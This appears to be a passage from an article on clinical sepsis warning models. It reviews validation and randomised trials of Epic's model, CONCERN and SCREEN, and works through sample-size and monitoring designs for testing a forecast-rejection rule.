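Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and lets each hospital adjust it to local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of septic patients ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a single threshold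 would catch different shares of septic patients at different hospitals. With thresholds set to catch 60%, 13% to 26% of alerts were right.

The new version also comes with a simple form of abstention. On Epic's advice, the hospitals disregarded scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, because early scores had varied too much in Epic's own tests. The evaluation therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count. They made up 9.8% to 30.1% of septic encounters, depending on the site. In Michigan, where the share was highest, the AUROC of 0.82 covers only about 70% of septic encounters. The rule may be sensible, but it affects patients who arrive already ill, and the reported accuracy does not include them.

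### Randomised trials of early warnings

In a randomised trial, chance determines whose care includes a warning system, so trends and seasons affect both groups. Hospitals usually randomise whole wards, because clinicians who see alerts for some patients may change how they care for others.

The most encouraging trial tested CONCERN, a machine-learning system that predicts deterioration from what nurses enter in the record. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. One of the developers said that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions, according to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

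CONCERN relies on patterns in how nurses document their work, whereas COMPOSER's designers tried to stop their network from using how often staff took measurements. These signs of nurses' concern may be the most useful information in the record, but they depend on local documentation habits. At a hospital with different habits, a patient with an ordinary illness could have a record unlike any in the training data. The trial's success does not show how well CONCERN would work there.

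SCREEN, a trial of 60,055 ward admissions at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, used a much simpler warning, which appeared if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts in random order. Critical Care Reviews reports raw mortality rates of 3.2% with the alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjustment for ward and time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%).

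The adjustment has a clear rationale, since more of the patients with visible alerts came later in the trial, during the pandemic, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the entire benefit depends on the adjustment being correct. There were also signs of harm. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest, new dialysis, and new *Clostridioides difficile* infections, a common complication of antibiotics, were all more frequent with the alerts.

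Smaller trials have mostly shown faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which an alert to doctors and pharmacists cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours and increased the days patients spent alive and out of hospital. The alert came from the same Epic sepsis model that had performed poorly in Michigan. A model with mediocre accuracy can apparently help when its alerts reach someone who can act on them, and without that even an accurate model can fail to help.

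*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomised trials of sepsis alerts. Among 3,409 patients with sepsis, the odds ratio for death was 0.84, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.18. Patients in the alert groups received antibiotics about five minutes earlier on average, but neither difference was significant. These results are compatible with a substantial benefit or a modest harm. The search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN and CONCERN were published.

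*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol for VITAL-MD, a trial of an AI system for predicting cardiac arrest on Korean wards. The trial has no results yet.

These trials all compare a warning system with usual care. Measuring the benefit of flagging unfamiliar patients would require comparing a system that withholds or flags uncertain forecasts with an otherwise identical system that does neither, and none of the trials makes that comparison.

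### How many patients a trial would need

The number of patients needed in each arm of a trial that compares two mortality rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the San Diego study's mortality rates of 11.4% and 9.5%, the formula gives about 4,100 patients with sepsis per arm.

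A trial of that size would be enough to test COMPOSER as a whole, but the rejection rule is only one part of the system and probably accounts for only part of the benefit. If it accounts for a quarter, COMPOSER with and without the rule would differ by 0.475 percentage points, and a trial comparing the two would need about 69,000 patients per arm. The two San Diego departments see roughly 2,900 patients with sepsis a year, so the first trial would take them about three years and the second about 48.

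A trial that randomises whole departments needs even more patients, because patients in the same department tend to have similar outcomes. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per department and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 200 patients per department and a correlation of only 0.01, this factor is about three, so even the smaller trial would need about 12,000 patients per arm.

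A more efficient trial would randomise only the patients whose forecasts the rule rejects, withholding the forecast for half and showing it for the rest. Suppose these patients make up 10% of those with sepsis and receive all of the rule's benefit. An average difference of 0.475 points across all patients then becomes 4.75 points among them, and the trial needs about 1,140 of these patients, 570 per arm. Finding them would require about 11,400 patients with sepsis, instead of 138,000.

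This design cannot detect benefits to other patients. If COMPOSER's rule helps mainly by reducing false alarms, nurses may pay more attention to the remaining alerts, which would benefit patients whose forecasts the rule accepts. Measuring that effect requires randomising departments or whole shifts.

### Outcomes that a hospital can measure sooner

A hospital that cannot run such a trial can still check whether the flag identifies bad forecasts. The software can store the risk it would have shown for each flagged patient, and staff can later compare these hidden forecasts with what happened. If 20% of alerts for unflagged patients are right and only 10% of the suppressed alerts for flagged patients would have been, about 200 alerts of each kind are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. COMPOSER produced 235 alerts a month in San Diego, so the visible alerts would take less than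 a month to collect.

The comparison is least biased while the whole system runs silently, because visible alerts prompt the cultures and antibiotics that help define sepsis. As in any test of a novelty score, it should match flagged and unflagged patients by predicted risk. If the hidden forecasts are as good as the others, the hospital is withholding useful information and should loosen the rule or drop it.

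Once the system is visible, a hospital can track flagged patients who develop sepsis. Their time to antibiotics is especially important to measure, because clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues missed more needed treatments when the model deferred to them. If flagged patients wait longer for antibiotics than unflagged patients with similar symptoms, that would suggest staff are taking the absence of a forecast as reassurance.

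In *From AUC to Action*, Kshatri (2026) recommends judging sepsis alerts in emergency departments by changes in care, such as earlier blood tests and faster appropriate antibiotics, and by the number of alerts and any increase in overtreatment or inequality. The measures of harm are as important as the measures of speed. In SCREEN, the share of patients who received intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert rose from 6.8% to 14.4%, but the infections and dialysis count against reading this as better care. The San Diego study did not examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, although a rule against false alarms should spare those patients unneeded antibiotics.
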